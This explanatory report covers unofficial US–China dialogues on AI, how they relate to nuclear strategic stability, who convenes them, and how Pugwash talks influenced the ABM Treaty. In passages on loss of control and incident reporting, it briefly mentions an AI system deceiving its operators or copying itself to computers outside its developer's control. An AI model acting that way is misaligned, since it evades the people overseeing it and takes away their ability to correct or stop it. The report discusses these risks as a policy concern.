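# Unofficial US–China dialogues on AI safety and their link to strategic stability talks

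## What are Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues, and what is strategic stability?

In unofficial US–China dialogues on artificial intelligence, American and Chinese scholars, scientists, former officials and sometimes serving officials discuss the dangers of AI without negotiating for their governments. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began one such dialogue in 2019. The two governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and agreed in 2026 on an official AI dialogue. Since the 1980s, they have also held talks on and off about nuclear weapons, which specialists call "strategic stability" talks. The two subjects are linked because the armed forces that hold nuclear weapons are adopting AI.

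### Three kinds of meeting

Diplomats sort meetings into "tracks". Track 1 is ordinary diplomacy, in which officials speak for their governments and can commit them. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined "Track Two" in 1981 for unofficial contacts between members of rival nations. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) distinguishes Track 1.5 from Track 2 by who attends. A Track 1.5 meeting mixes outside experts with government officials who take part in an unofficial capacity, while a Track 2 meeting has no government participants.

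Suppose thirty Americans and Chinese spend two days in a Singapore hotel discussing what a navy should do if the other side's unmanned, AI-steered vessel rams one of its ships.

A Track 2 meeting might bring together a retired American admiral, a retired Chinese colonel, some professors and a few computer scientists. They know their governments' positions but need not defend them. They meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. The admiral can therefore admit that most captains would assume a collision was an attack, without being named in the press. The group might then draft a nonbinding list of signals that the two navies could exchange after a collision. Canadian Government Executive, a magazine for public servants, describes such dialogues as quiet rather than secret.

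A Track 2 meeting becomes Track 1.5 if, for example, a serving official from each foreign ministry attends in a personal capacity. The officials still cannot promise anything, but they can suggest an idea, see how the other side reacts, and report back to their ministries. The drawback, as USIP notes, is that people sometimes speak more openly when no official is in the room.

In the Track 1 version, the officials lead delegations and speak under instructions. The two governments agree on what stays confidential, and each usually publishes its own account of the meeting, called a "readout". If the governments adopt the list of signals, they order their navies to use it.

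Real meetings fit these categories only loosely. Some practitioners also use "Track 1.5" for meetings whose participants hold no office but work under something close to government instructions. A Chinese professor in a Track 2 dialogue may also advise the government, since academics tend to fill China's official advisory bodies, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024). A former American official may return to government after the next election.

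### Strategic stability: two arsenals and a sum

Specialists have used "strategic stability" for decades without agreeing on what it means. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) reports that Edward Warner, an American arms control negotiator, distinguished three usages. In the narrowest sense, rivals have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up their nuclear forces (arms-race stability). More broadly, the term means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. In the broadest sense, it means peaceful and harmonious relations generally. American governments have mostly used the narrowest sense.

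The idea behind crisis stability comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1958 compared two nuclear powers to a homeowner and a burglar who meet with guns drawn. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other, equally afraid, is about to shoot. Joshua Pollack retold the story in a 2017 talk to physicists, stressing that a temptation too small to cause an attack by itself can grow as each side guesses what the other will do.

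Whether a country is tempted to strike first depends partly on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles, all in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires everything destroys 50 enemy missiles and has none left, while the enemy still has 50. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep the other 80. Both governments can work this out, so even a leader who does not want war may launch first for fear of losing the whole force by waiting.

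The United States and the Soviet Union did build missiles with ten or more warheads, as the Arms Control Association records. *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021), on the research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, explains and questions the analysts' "use them or lose them" reasoning.

One remedy is to make some weapons impossible to find. If each country in the example moves 20 of its ten-warhead missiles to submarines, even a perfect strike on the silos leaves 200 warheads for retaliation. Strategists call the result mutual vulnerability. Neither side can disarm the other, so neither gains by striking first. The essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that stability was never the only goal, since Schelling also advised American leaders to exploit nuclear risk for bargaining.

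Arms-race stability follows from the same calculation over a longer period. A country that fears losing its silos to an attack will build more missiles, or mobile ones, and its rival may see the build-up as preparation for attack. Acton therefore treats the two kinds of stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. China, for example, long protected a very small arsenal by hiding its size, then turned to mobile missiles and submarines as American detection improved, according to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. Missile defence alarms Chinese experts most, because a few interceptors might be enough to stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

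Acton lists emotion, bad advice, misperception and poor communication among the factors that could push a government to strike early but that Cold War models could not measure. Much of the concern about AI is about factors of this kind.

### What China means by the phrase

*Conventional Challenges to Strategic Stability* (Zhao, 2018) reports that Chinese experts have traditionally used "strategic stability" to mean the overall stability of a relationship between two countries, including political and diplomatic factors as well as military ones. It also finds that they increasingly use the phrase to mean mutual nuclear vulnerability. The Brookings essay still describes two schools. The holistic school, which is influential among foreign policy practitioners, treats nuclear weapons as one factor among many. The narrower school, to which the essay's author belongs, considers only the incentives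 for nuclear attack and arms racing. Its members are the technical and military scholars who often attend nuclear dialogues.

The broad sense of the term appeared in official wording in May 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) that the presidents had agreed to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi gave it four parts: cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences, and peace that both sides can expect. None of the four mentions nuclear weapons. Davenport (2026) judges in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* that the phrase concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance.

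The White House repeated the phrase but gave it less content. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu finds that Washington tied it to fairness, reciprocity and a list of trade results, while Beijing tied it to respect for China's "core interests", Taiwan above all. So if someone proposes "strategic stability talks", an American may expect a discussion of warheads and warning systems, while a Chinese counterpart can reasonably reply that arms sales to Taiwan belong on the agenda. Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, which presents the views of an analyst at a Beijing think tank, lists the meaning of the term among the points still in dispute.

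American experts don't always use the classical definition either. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), those in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue define strategic stability as an impermanent condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. This definition covers both nuclear and conventional force. From here on, this report uses the term in its narrow nuclear sense except when discussing the Chinese formula.

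### How AI could upset stability

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep the launch decision in human hands, but AI could still be used in earlier steps, such as sorting radar and satellite data, ranking threats or drafting options. A president would still decide, but might have only minutes to respond to a confident but mistaken warning. Pollack describes the older form of this danger, in which keeping missiles ready to launch on warning should discourage an attack but also means that a false warning could start a war. AI could increase or reduce the danger, since a reliable system might produce fewer false alarms. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts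 are cautiously optimistic*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS considers a total ban on AI in these systems unrealistic and wants agreed red lines instead.

A cyberattack could do the damage from outside. The satellites and long-range radars used in conventional war also detect nuclear attacks, so, as Pollack argues, a strike on them could look like the start of a nuclear attack. A strike on command networks that carry both conventional and nuclear orders could look the same. APLN's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* gives the example of satellite ground stations, where an intrusion could compromise nuclear command. AI can help an attacker find and exploit weaknesses faster and in more places. The defender may be unable to tell whether an intruder is there to spy or to disable the warning system before a launch.

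The remaining danger starts in a conventional crisis. Armed forces want AI to shorten the time between spotting a target and hitting it, which leaves leaders less time to find out what happened. In the Singapore example, one vessel's faulty steering might trigger an automated recommendation to fire before anyone has telephoned. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua CISS, warns in AI Safety in China's survey that the other side could misread a malfunction as a deliberate attack. The Brookings glossary calls such a sequence unintentional escalation, in which one side, without intending or foreseeing it, crosses a line that the other considers significant. The crisis could turn nuclear if one side attacks missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, because the other may conclude that its nuclear force is the target.

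The cyber danger is the best supported of the three, because the shared satellites and radars already exist. How serious the other two are depends on how much each military uses AI in its procedures and how much time its commanders leave for checking, and outsiders can mostly only guess at both.

### Dangers that are not nuclear

Many AI dangers that Americans and Chinese discuss are unrelated to the nuclear balance. One is misuse, such as when a terrorist group or criminal gang uses a capable model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, which the Brookings glossary defines as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. Chinese official bodies worry about both. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) report growing concern in a Chinese standards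 roadmap about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

In a stability problem, each government fears the other, and what reassures one may weaken the other. Both are potential victims of a terrorist or a runaway AI system, so the case for cooperating against those threats is easier to make. Sharing safety techniques can still be hard, because, as *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) notes, some of them also make AI systems more useful to a rival. The categories can also overlap. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), Liu Chong's think tank, has warned that loss of control over AI could cause trouble in the nuclear domain and others.

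### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Governments that distrust each other can use arms control to limit weapons and confidence-building measures to reduce misunderstanding. New START, an arms control treaty that expired in February 2026, restricted American and Russian nuclear forces but did not cover China. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) defines confidence-building measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, to lower the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. A standard example is advance notice of missile tests. Russia has notification arrangements with both the United States and China, but Washington and Beijing have none with each other, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026).

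According to Lonergan, confidence-building measures include the official AI dialogue of 2026 and the channel for reporting AI incidents that the governments agreed to set up in September. Neither would limit AI development in either country, and neither comes with verification or enforcement. Rivals can accept such measures because they give up little by doing so. For the same reason, the measures offer little protection against a government that means harm, and a hotline only helps if the other side answers.

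### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually distinguish AI safety, which concerns harm from a system that fails or escapes control, from AI security, which concerns hostile people. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. According to Sheehan, it can mean anything from extreme risks to the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content, and only context shows which is meant.

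Analysts disagree about how much this hides. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which Scott Singer, Sheehan's co-author, saw as showing a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls the convergence imagined. It cites Chinese standards, issued in March 2025 with input from ten of the signatories, that require developers to test models for 31 risks. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. But when the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight of AI *anquan* in July 2024, the clause appeared near provisions on food, drugs and biosecurity, and Sheehan infers that it referred to large-scale public hazards rather than content.

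Negotiators can run into trouble when both sides sign the same sentence but understand it differently. An American might take a promise to report "AI safety incidents" to mean reporting a model that evades its operators. Chinese officials could read it as covering a data breach, or a foreign chatbot that spreads forbidden political views in China. Naming the specific event in the text, such as an AI system copying itself to computers outside its developer's control, leaves less room for misunderstanding.

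## Which unofficial US–China dialogues on AI exist, and who runs them?

Concordia AI, a Beijing group which publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, keeps a database of Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted eight dialogues since 2022 that focused on AI. Only two dealt mainly with "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and narrower systems with dangerous abilities, such as some used in bioengineering. In September 2026, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Concordia AI had counted twelve. His figure may come from the 2026 edition of Concordia AI's report, released two months earlier, but his article does not list the twelve dialogues.

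The 2024 figure counts each series of meetings once, so the scientists' dialogue counted as one even though it had already met twice. The figure covers all Western countries, so a dialogue between Chinese and Europeans can qualify. It leaves out general dialogues in which AI is one of several subjects, which are far more common. Concordia AI put the number of unofficial US–China dialogues on all subjects at 40 or more. Kimmel calls the twelve "Track IIs", while the eight could include Track 1.5 dialogues, so the rise from eight to twelve shows growth only if both counts used the same definition.

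### Security experts and retired officers

The best documented series is between Brookings and Tsinghua CISS. Chris Meserole, who helped start it at Brookings, recalled in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race around 2018, but the two sides communicated very little about it. Meserole believed that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between two powers and then spread to others, and hoped that norms for AI could do the same. In July 2019, Tsinghua devoted a session of its World Peace Forum to AI. Brookings then proposed a bilateral dialogue to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and the first round took place that October.

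*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds since then, a little over two a year. The teams meet in third countries, though they met online during the pandemic. Their membership has been fairly stable. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, was leading the American team in early 2025, and Xiao Qian of CISS has taken part from the beginning. The latest round, in Munich in February 2026, drew more than 40 people, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

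Private donors pay for the dialogue. Kahl said it would not be possible without the Minderoo Foundation, founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) also names the Berggruen Institute. There is little public information about who funds the other dialogues. The American participants hold no government office. David Edelman, a former government official, argued in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that this distance from government is useful because governments keep "total deniability" over what the group produces.

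Specialists in military AI meet in separate talks, whose conveners are harder to identify. In May 2024, around the time of the first official AI talks in Geneva, American and Chinese experts met in Thailand. They included Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that an expert added AI to an existing series of talks around 2018. The American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again after it. The article does not name a convener.

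The same circle of people probably worked on a code of conduct for military AI and then on standards for testing it. Shanahan said that when he joined, around 2020, the group was drafting a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, convened a two-year consultation among Chinese, American and other experts that produced its *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*. The Americans went to Thailand hoping to finalise standards for testing military AI, and seven months later an international group finished a white paper on the subject. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, summarises the white paper, and an organisation called INHR holds the full text. However, neither the code nor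 the summary mentions the Thailand meeting.

The military talks also draw participants from more countries than the Brookings series. Indians and Europeans helped write the white paper, and Russians had attended earlier meetings. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue run a China–Europe series, which has no American side. They held its fifth round in Munich on 10 February 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the 5th Round of "China-Europe Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Brookings round opened in the same city the next day.

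Nuclear weapons come up in both the Brookings and the military talks. The February 2026 round in Munich discussed how AI affects nuclear security, and Shanahan cited AI in nuclear command and control as a reason for taking part. Arms control experts also have their own, older dialogues on nuclear weapons, but Concordia AI's count would not include them just because they added a session on AI.

### Scientists, economists and companies

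Computer scientists lead the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meetings, in October 2023 and March 2024. By July 2025 the group had met four times, most recently in Shanghai. Its meetings end in public statements on extreme risks. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists policy advisers and company people among the Shanghai signatories, including a co-founder of the Chinese AI developer Stepfun, and Fu Ying also signed.

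Other think tanks treat AI as a matter of policy and commerce. In April 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and CISS held an online dialogue on US–China cooperation and competition over AI and on the spread of AI to developing countries, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025). Scott Singer of Carnegie also convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts (Singer and Munga 2026, author note).

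The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit involved in exchanges with China since 1972, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Former officials, scholars and business people spent four days in Beijing at the dialogue's eighth meeting. The National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the delegates by name, which is unusual.

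The China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue includes serving officials and covers more than AI. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), representatives of Chinese government agencies met American participants, including the Asia Society, in Beijing in August 2026 to discuss AI, trade and political trust. China Daily (2026) reports that Wang Huning, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, received the American delegates. No Track 2 dialogue on AI has a comparable public record of access to senior leaders, though a meeting that must cover the whole US–China relationship may leave little time for AI.

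The table sets out the main dialogues with a public record. All are Track 2 except the one whose title says otherwise.

| Dialogue | Conveners | Meetings | Participants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and national security | Brookings, Tsinghua CISS | 14 rounds from October 2019 to February 2026 | Over 40 Americans and Chinese at the latest of these | Xiao and colleagues; Tsinghua CISS |
| Code of conduct for military AI | Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Two years of consultation, in person and online | Scholars and former officials from China, the US and elsewhere | Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue |
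| Testing of military AI | Uncertain; INHR holds the paper | Nearly two years, ending in December 2024 | Scholars and former officials from the US, China, India, Europe and elsewhere | CNAS |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Leading computer scientists | Four from October 2023 to July 2025 | Scientists, policy advisers and company people from several countries | Concordia AI |
| China-U.S. Track II Dialogue | Carnegie, Tsinghua CISS | April 2025, online | American and Chinese experts | Tsinghua CISS |
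| Digital economy | National Committee, China-U.S. Green Fund | Eighth meeting in October 2025 | Former officials, scholars and business people from both countries | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations |
| China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue | Chinese hosts, with the Asia Society taking part | Three since 2023 | Serving Chinese officials, and experts from both countries | MLex |
| China–Europe dialogue on AI | Tsinghua CISS, Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Five from 2024 to February 2026 | Over 20 Chinese and Europeans at the fifth | Tsinghua CISS |

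CISS co-hosts three of the eight. Fu Ying, who helped found the Brookings series, also signed the scientists' statement in Shanghai. The dozen dialogues therefore don't necessarily involve separate groups of people, and a fairly small circle may be doing much of the talking on the Chinese side. This overlap makes it easier to carry ideas between meetings, but it also makes agreement across several dialogues weaker evidence of a broad Chinese view than it seems.

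### Private meetings around public conferences

Organisers often hold closed meetings alongside a public conference because the people they want are already in town. The World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event, now attracts the most such meetings. IDAIS met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, and the conference opened the next day. During the conference period, Concordia AI, Carnegie, CISS and three other institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Participants came from companies, universities and international organisations on several continents, and met under the Chatham House Rule.

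Some of the private meetings in Shanghai included senior officials. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns of extreme risks from AI, met the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, who also sits on the Politburo. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, joined them. Hinton separately met a vice minister of science and technology. These meetings don't fit neatly into any of the three tracks because the officials were meeting people who didn't represent anyone. According to Concordia AI, the official accounts mention safety but not which risks the two sides discussed.

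The conference has since become more political. Premier Li Qiang opened it in 2025, and according to Concordia AI, Xi attended for the first time in 2026. High-level backing brings more influential people to Shanghai. It also means foreign experts hold their private talks alongside an event where Beijing promotes its own plans for governing AI.

Some dialogues also meet in European cities, which are more neutral ground. The Brookings teams timed their February 2025 round to coincide with the Munich Security Conference. In June 2026, a CISS delegation took part in both UN consultations on military AI and Track 2 dialogues in Geneva, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Participates in International AI Conferences and Academic Exchanges in Geneva* (2026).

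### Why the number of dialogues grew

Concordia AI found that the number of dialogues rose in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Until then, AI had been a niche subject for diplomats. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the Brookings–Tsinghua working group on terminology in September 2023, recalled that by then everyone in international security was talking about the risks of AI. China's reopening to travellers early that year probably also helped by making in-person meetings possible again.

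Meanwhile, official contact had shrunk. Beijing suspended military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then House Speaker, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran, then the senior China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the administration used Track 2 dialogues to float ideas for resuming those talks. Her example concerns military contacts in general, but it shows why a government might welcome unofficial meetings when official ones stop. The two governments met once on AI, in May 2024, and did not meet on it again for two years. Kimmel credits unofficial dialogues with bringing critical safety risks to light during that gap.

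Some of the growth also comes from older dialogues adding AI to their agendas. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, runs a wide-ranging dialogue on economics that now includes AI, and the China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue covers AI alongside trade. Whether these count as AI dialogues depends on how much of the meeting must be about AI.

The week before the September 2026 summit in Washington, NPR described a "buzzing" set of contacts, while the governments were accusing each other over chips and stolen technology. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology, had joined several Track 2 discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. She called them "very substantive" and heard a shared sense of vulnerability. Shanahan also noticed a change, with Chinese participants admitting that their country was behind in some areas but arguing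 that AI was too important not to discuss.

NPR gives no figures, and most of the people it quotes run or attend the dialogues, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat. They were frank about the dialogues' limits, though. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that Track 2 talks need some support from both governments and cannot make up for a lack of leadership. NPR also found that Americans tend to raise cyberattacks and loss of control, while the Chinese tend to think more about the stability of their political system and their dependence on foreign hardware.

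### Who is missing

Outsiders can verify very little about these dialogues. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may not reveal who said what, and many organisers also withhold attendees' names. CISS's notice of the February 2026 round with Brookings gives the topics and the number of participants, but no list of names or transcript. The Americans who went to Thailand asked DefenseScoop to hold its article until the meeting was over, and one of them spoke only anonymously. Concordia AI's figures are best read as a minimum, because dialogues that are never announced don't appear in any database.

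The available records show clear gaps in who takes part. In 2024 Concordia AI found that participants were mostly foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists, company representatives or specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Xu and Sun (2024) made the same criticism a month later in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, but they list Concordia AI's earlier survey of the dialogues among their resources, so theirs is not really an independent finding. They worried that such a group would dwell on geopolitics and neglect technical remedies.

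This gap has narrowed somewhat. IDAIS put scientists in charge, and Stepfun's co-founder took part in Shanghai. Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) includes Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute among its guests with long experience of Track 2. Meserole now heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. Even so, people who build the most capable models are still a small share of the publicly named participants.

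None of the public accounts of these dialogues names a serving officer of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. This is the most serious absence for anyone interested in nuclear risk. The code of conduct drew on "current academics and former officials", some with military backgrounds. In the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of CISS says that think tanks, scholars and retired military officers should carry on Track 2 talks about military AI.

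A US–China dialogue that is not specific to AI suggests how senior the retired officers who take part can be. Tsinghua CISS's *Da Wei Attends the Third Meeting* (2026) describes a Chinese delegation's trip to New York in February 2026 for a senior-level meeting with the National Committee. The Chinese version of the notice lists Yao Qin, a former deputy head of the office that handles foreign military relations for the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA.

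Because the participant lists are closed, there is some doubt about whether serving officials take part. The anonymous American in DefenseScoop's article recalled a "Chinese official" who once suggested, perhaps as a joke, that a 75 per cent safety level would be enough for military AI. The remark may have come from a former official, or a serving official may have sat in on a Track 2 meeting.

PLA scholars do talk within China with the Chinese experts who join these dialogues. The National Defense University, a military academy, took part in a CISS forum on AI and international security in January 2026, as did the Fudan University centre that reported it (CGAIG, 2026). Chinese participants in the dialogues can therefore hear military views and pass some on. They may know much less about which AI systems the PLA has in service, or what its commanders would do if one failed.

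No serving officers are publicly known to be on the American teams either, but the teams' briefings at the Pentagon give them a known link to the armed forces. The American participant who described those contacts could only "hope the same thing happens" on the Chinese side.

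## How can unofficial talks influence governments, and what did they do for nuclear arms control?

Scholars of unofficial diplomacy use "transfer" to mean the movement of ideas, information or contacts from a dialogue into government policy. Experts from rival countries meet and work out shared terms or a proposal, then bring the results to their governments by briefing officials or becoming officials themselves. Governments may adopt, adapt or ignore the ideas. Peter Jones, a former official who studies and runs Track 2 (unofficial) dialogues at the University of Ottawa, gives an example in Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015). Some of the Iranians and Westerners who worked on the 2015 nuclear deal had met years earlier in unofficial talks. Jones doubts that those talks caused the deal, but is certain that they made the negotiators familiar enough with each other's concerns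 to think a deal was possible.

### What has to go right

Organisers first have to find participants whom officials at home will listen to. They often choose retired ambassadors, generals and ministers, who know how a ministry works. Few such people exist, and Jones warns that they tend to think alike. He describes a trade-off that practitioners call the "autonomy dilemma", in which insiders can get officials to consider an idea but may have no new ones, while independent thinkers may have many new ideas that no official will read. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist who ran workshops for Israelis and Palestinians from the 1970s, saw a similar difficulty. Participants whose views change a great deal during the meetings may no longer be able to persuade anyone outside them.

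The group then needs a common vocabulary and something worth proposing. Many organisers use what Jones calls a problem-solving workshop, in which participants set aside their governments' positions and analyse the dispute together. The workshop can go wrong if participants read out prepared statements or agree on wording that each side understands differently.

Bringing the results of unofficial talks back to governments is hard because officials distrust ideas from outside the bureaucracy and fear losing control of an issue. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, worried that unofficial talks would confuse other countries about Washington's position. His *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* describes him telling foreign governments more than once that Washington had nothing to do with a particular initiative. He came to value such talks after leaving office,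 when he had time to take part in them. Officials' lack of time can also give outsiders influence. David Edelman, who has been both an official and an outsider, told Brookings that officials cannot spend a hundred hours in discussion or write fifty-page studies, so they rely on people who can.

Jones finds that Track 2 proposals get furthest when officials happen to be looking for a new approach. He argues that earlier talks, which some people consider a waste of effort, can help bring such a moment about by showing that alternatives exist and building a group of credible people to argue for them. He may be right, but the claim is hard to test, because one can credit the talks with any policy change that follows and otherwise say that they need more time to have an effect.

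Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) adapted this advice in *International AI safety dialogues*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They had in mind meetings where American and Chinese technical experts discuss catastrophic accidents with advanced AI. They recommend funders without a political reputation, a fairly neutral location such as Singapore or Switzerland, and some participants from third countries, so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two powers. They advise facilitators to run it as a joint inquiry and give technical questions a good share of the agenda, since these more often have answers that everyone can accept. Compiling a glossary together helps the experts with language and gives them practice in cooperating.

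They are less certain about publicity. They favour hiding who said what, but are unsure whether to hide who attended. Secrecy protects participants from political attacks at home, but it denies them credit and makes the meeting less credible. They suggest that organisers consider publishing a joint account afterwards, because each country might otherwise hold back from safety measures, believing that nobody on the other side cares about the danger.

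Guest and colleagues also list ways in which a dialogue could do harm. Participants might come away more excited about powerful AI than worried by it, or pass on technical knowledge that helps a rival to build it. They might also damage their standing by meeting an adversary. To keep the talk off competition, Guest and colleagues suggest not dwelling on military uses of AI, which would rule out much of what Brookings and Tsinghua CISS discuss. These warnings and suggestions are informed judgement rather than tested method, based mainly on three historical cases, the writers' own experience, and handbooks that are mostly about ending violent conflicts.

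### Pugwash and the treaty on missile defence

The best-known of those cases began in 1957, when the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and discuss nuclear weapons. Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss them at the time. The Pugwash conferences became regular, and somebody at the 1960 conference in Moscow proposed a smaller Soviet–American study group. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led its American side from 1962 until the group ended in 1975. Kubbig (1996) argues in *Communicators in the Cold War* that the scientists needed this smaller forum to have any real political effect.

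The Americans used these meetings to argue against missile defence, because it can favour the side that strikes first. Suppose each country has 1,000 warheads and enough interceptors to stop 150. A country that waits to be attacked faces 1,000 warheads and suffers 850 explosions. If it strikes first and destroys all but 200 of the enemy's warheads, its interceptors stop 150 of those and only 50 get through. Missile defence therefore helps the attacker much more than the victim of a surprise attack, which gives each side more reason to fear the other in a crisis. In calmer times, a rival's cheapest response is to build more warheads.

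According to *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989), American scientists told Soviet colleagues in 1964 that missile defences would not stop a determined enemy and would speed up the arms race. They proposed a treaty to limit them. The idea was unfamiliar to the Soviet side, whose military planners still wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964. Two Americans who met him before and after further informal meetings that year said he had become noticeably more sympathetic.

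That detail comes from Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. Rani checks each step of the story, working mainly from *Unarmed Forces*, a book by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. Soviet participants had personal and institutional links to the country's leaders, and some of their scientific superiors were close to the top leadership. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* makes a similar point, that the West influenced the East more than the reverse because some Soviet scientists could sway policy.

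Soviet leaders also followed the talks. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them, and their disagreement attracted attention in Moscow. That December, Soviet officials sat in on a meeting of the study group. In 1972, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites. They reduced the limit to one in 1974.

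Kubbig gives the scientists much of the credit, writing that they radically changed the Soviet position. Evangelista also thinks their influence was significant. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that people closely involved in the negotiations credited the conferences directly. He also points out that little money was involved. The American branch of Pugwash thought it needed $50,000 in 1963 and got by on about half that in most years.

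Rani finds strong evidence that the Americans changed Soviet scientists' minds, but very little direct evidence of what those scientists then told their leaders. American officials were also making the same argument to Moscow. She considers two explanations of the Soviet decision about equally likely. In one, the leaders' technical advisers had already concluded that missile defence would not work, so the leaders lost nothing by accepting a limit and gained a diplomatic success. In the other, which is Evangelista's, some advisers still hoped it would work, and the leaders would not have given up the option without the scientists' warnings. Rani still counts the treaty as a big win for Track 2, but that verdict is too strong if the two explanations are about equally likely.

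Americans also supported the ABM Treaty for more than one reason. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that the treaty's supporters combined the goals of disarmament, stability and national advantage. The scientists' argument about stability may have been the most intellectually satisfying reason for the treaty, but not the decisive one.

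The treaty's achievements are also debatable. The Soviet arsenal kept growing quickly after 1972, and Rani doubts it would have grown much faster if missile defences had been allowed. She thinks the treaty helped mainly by improving relations and making later negotiations easier. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

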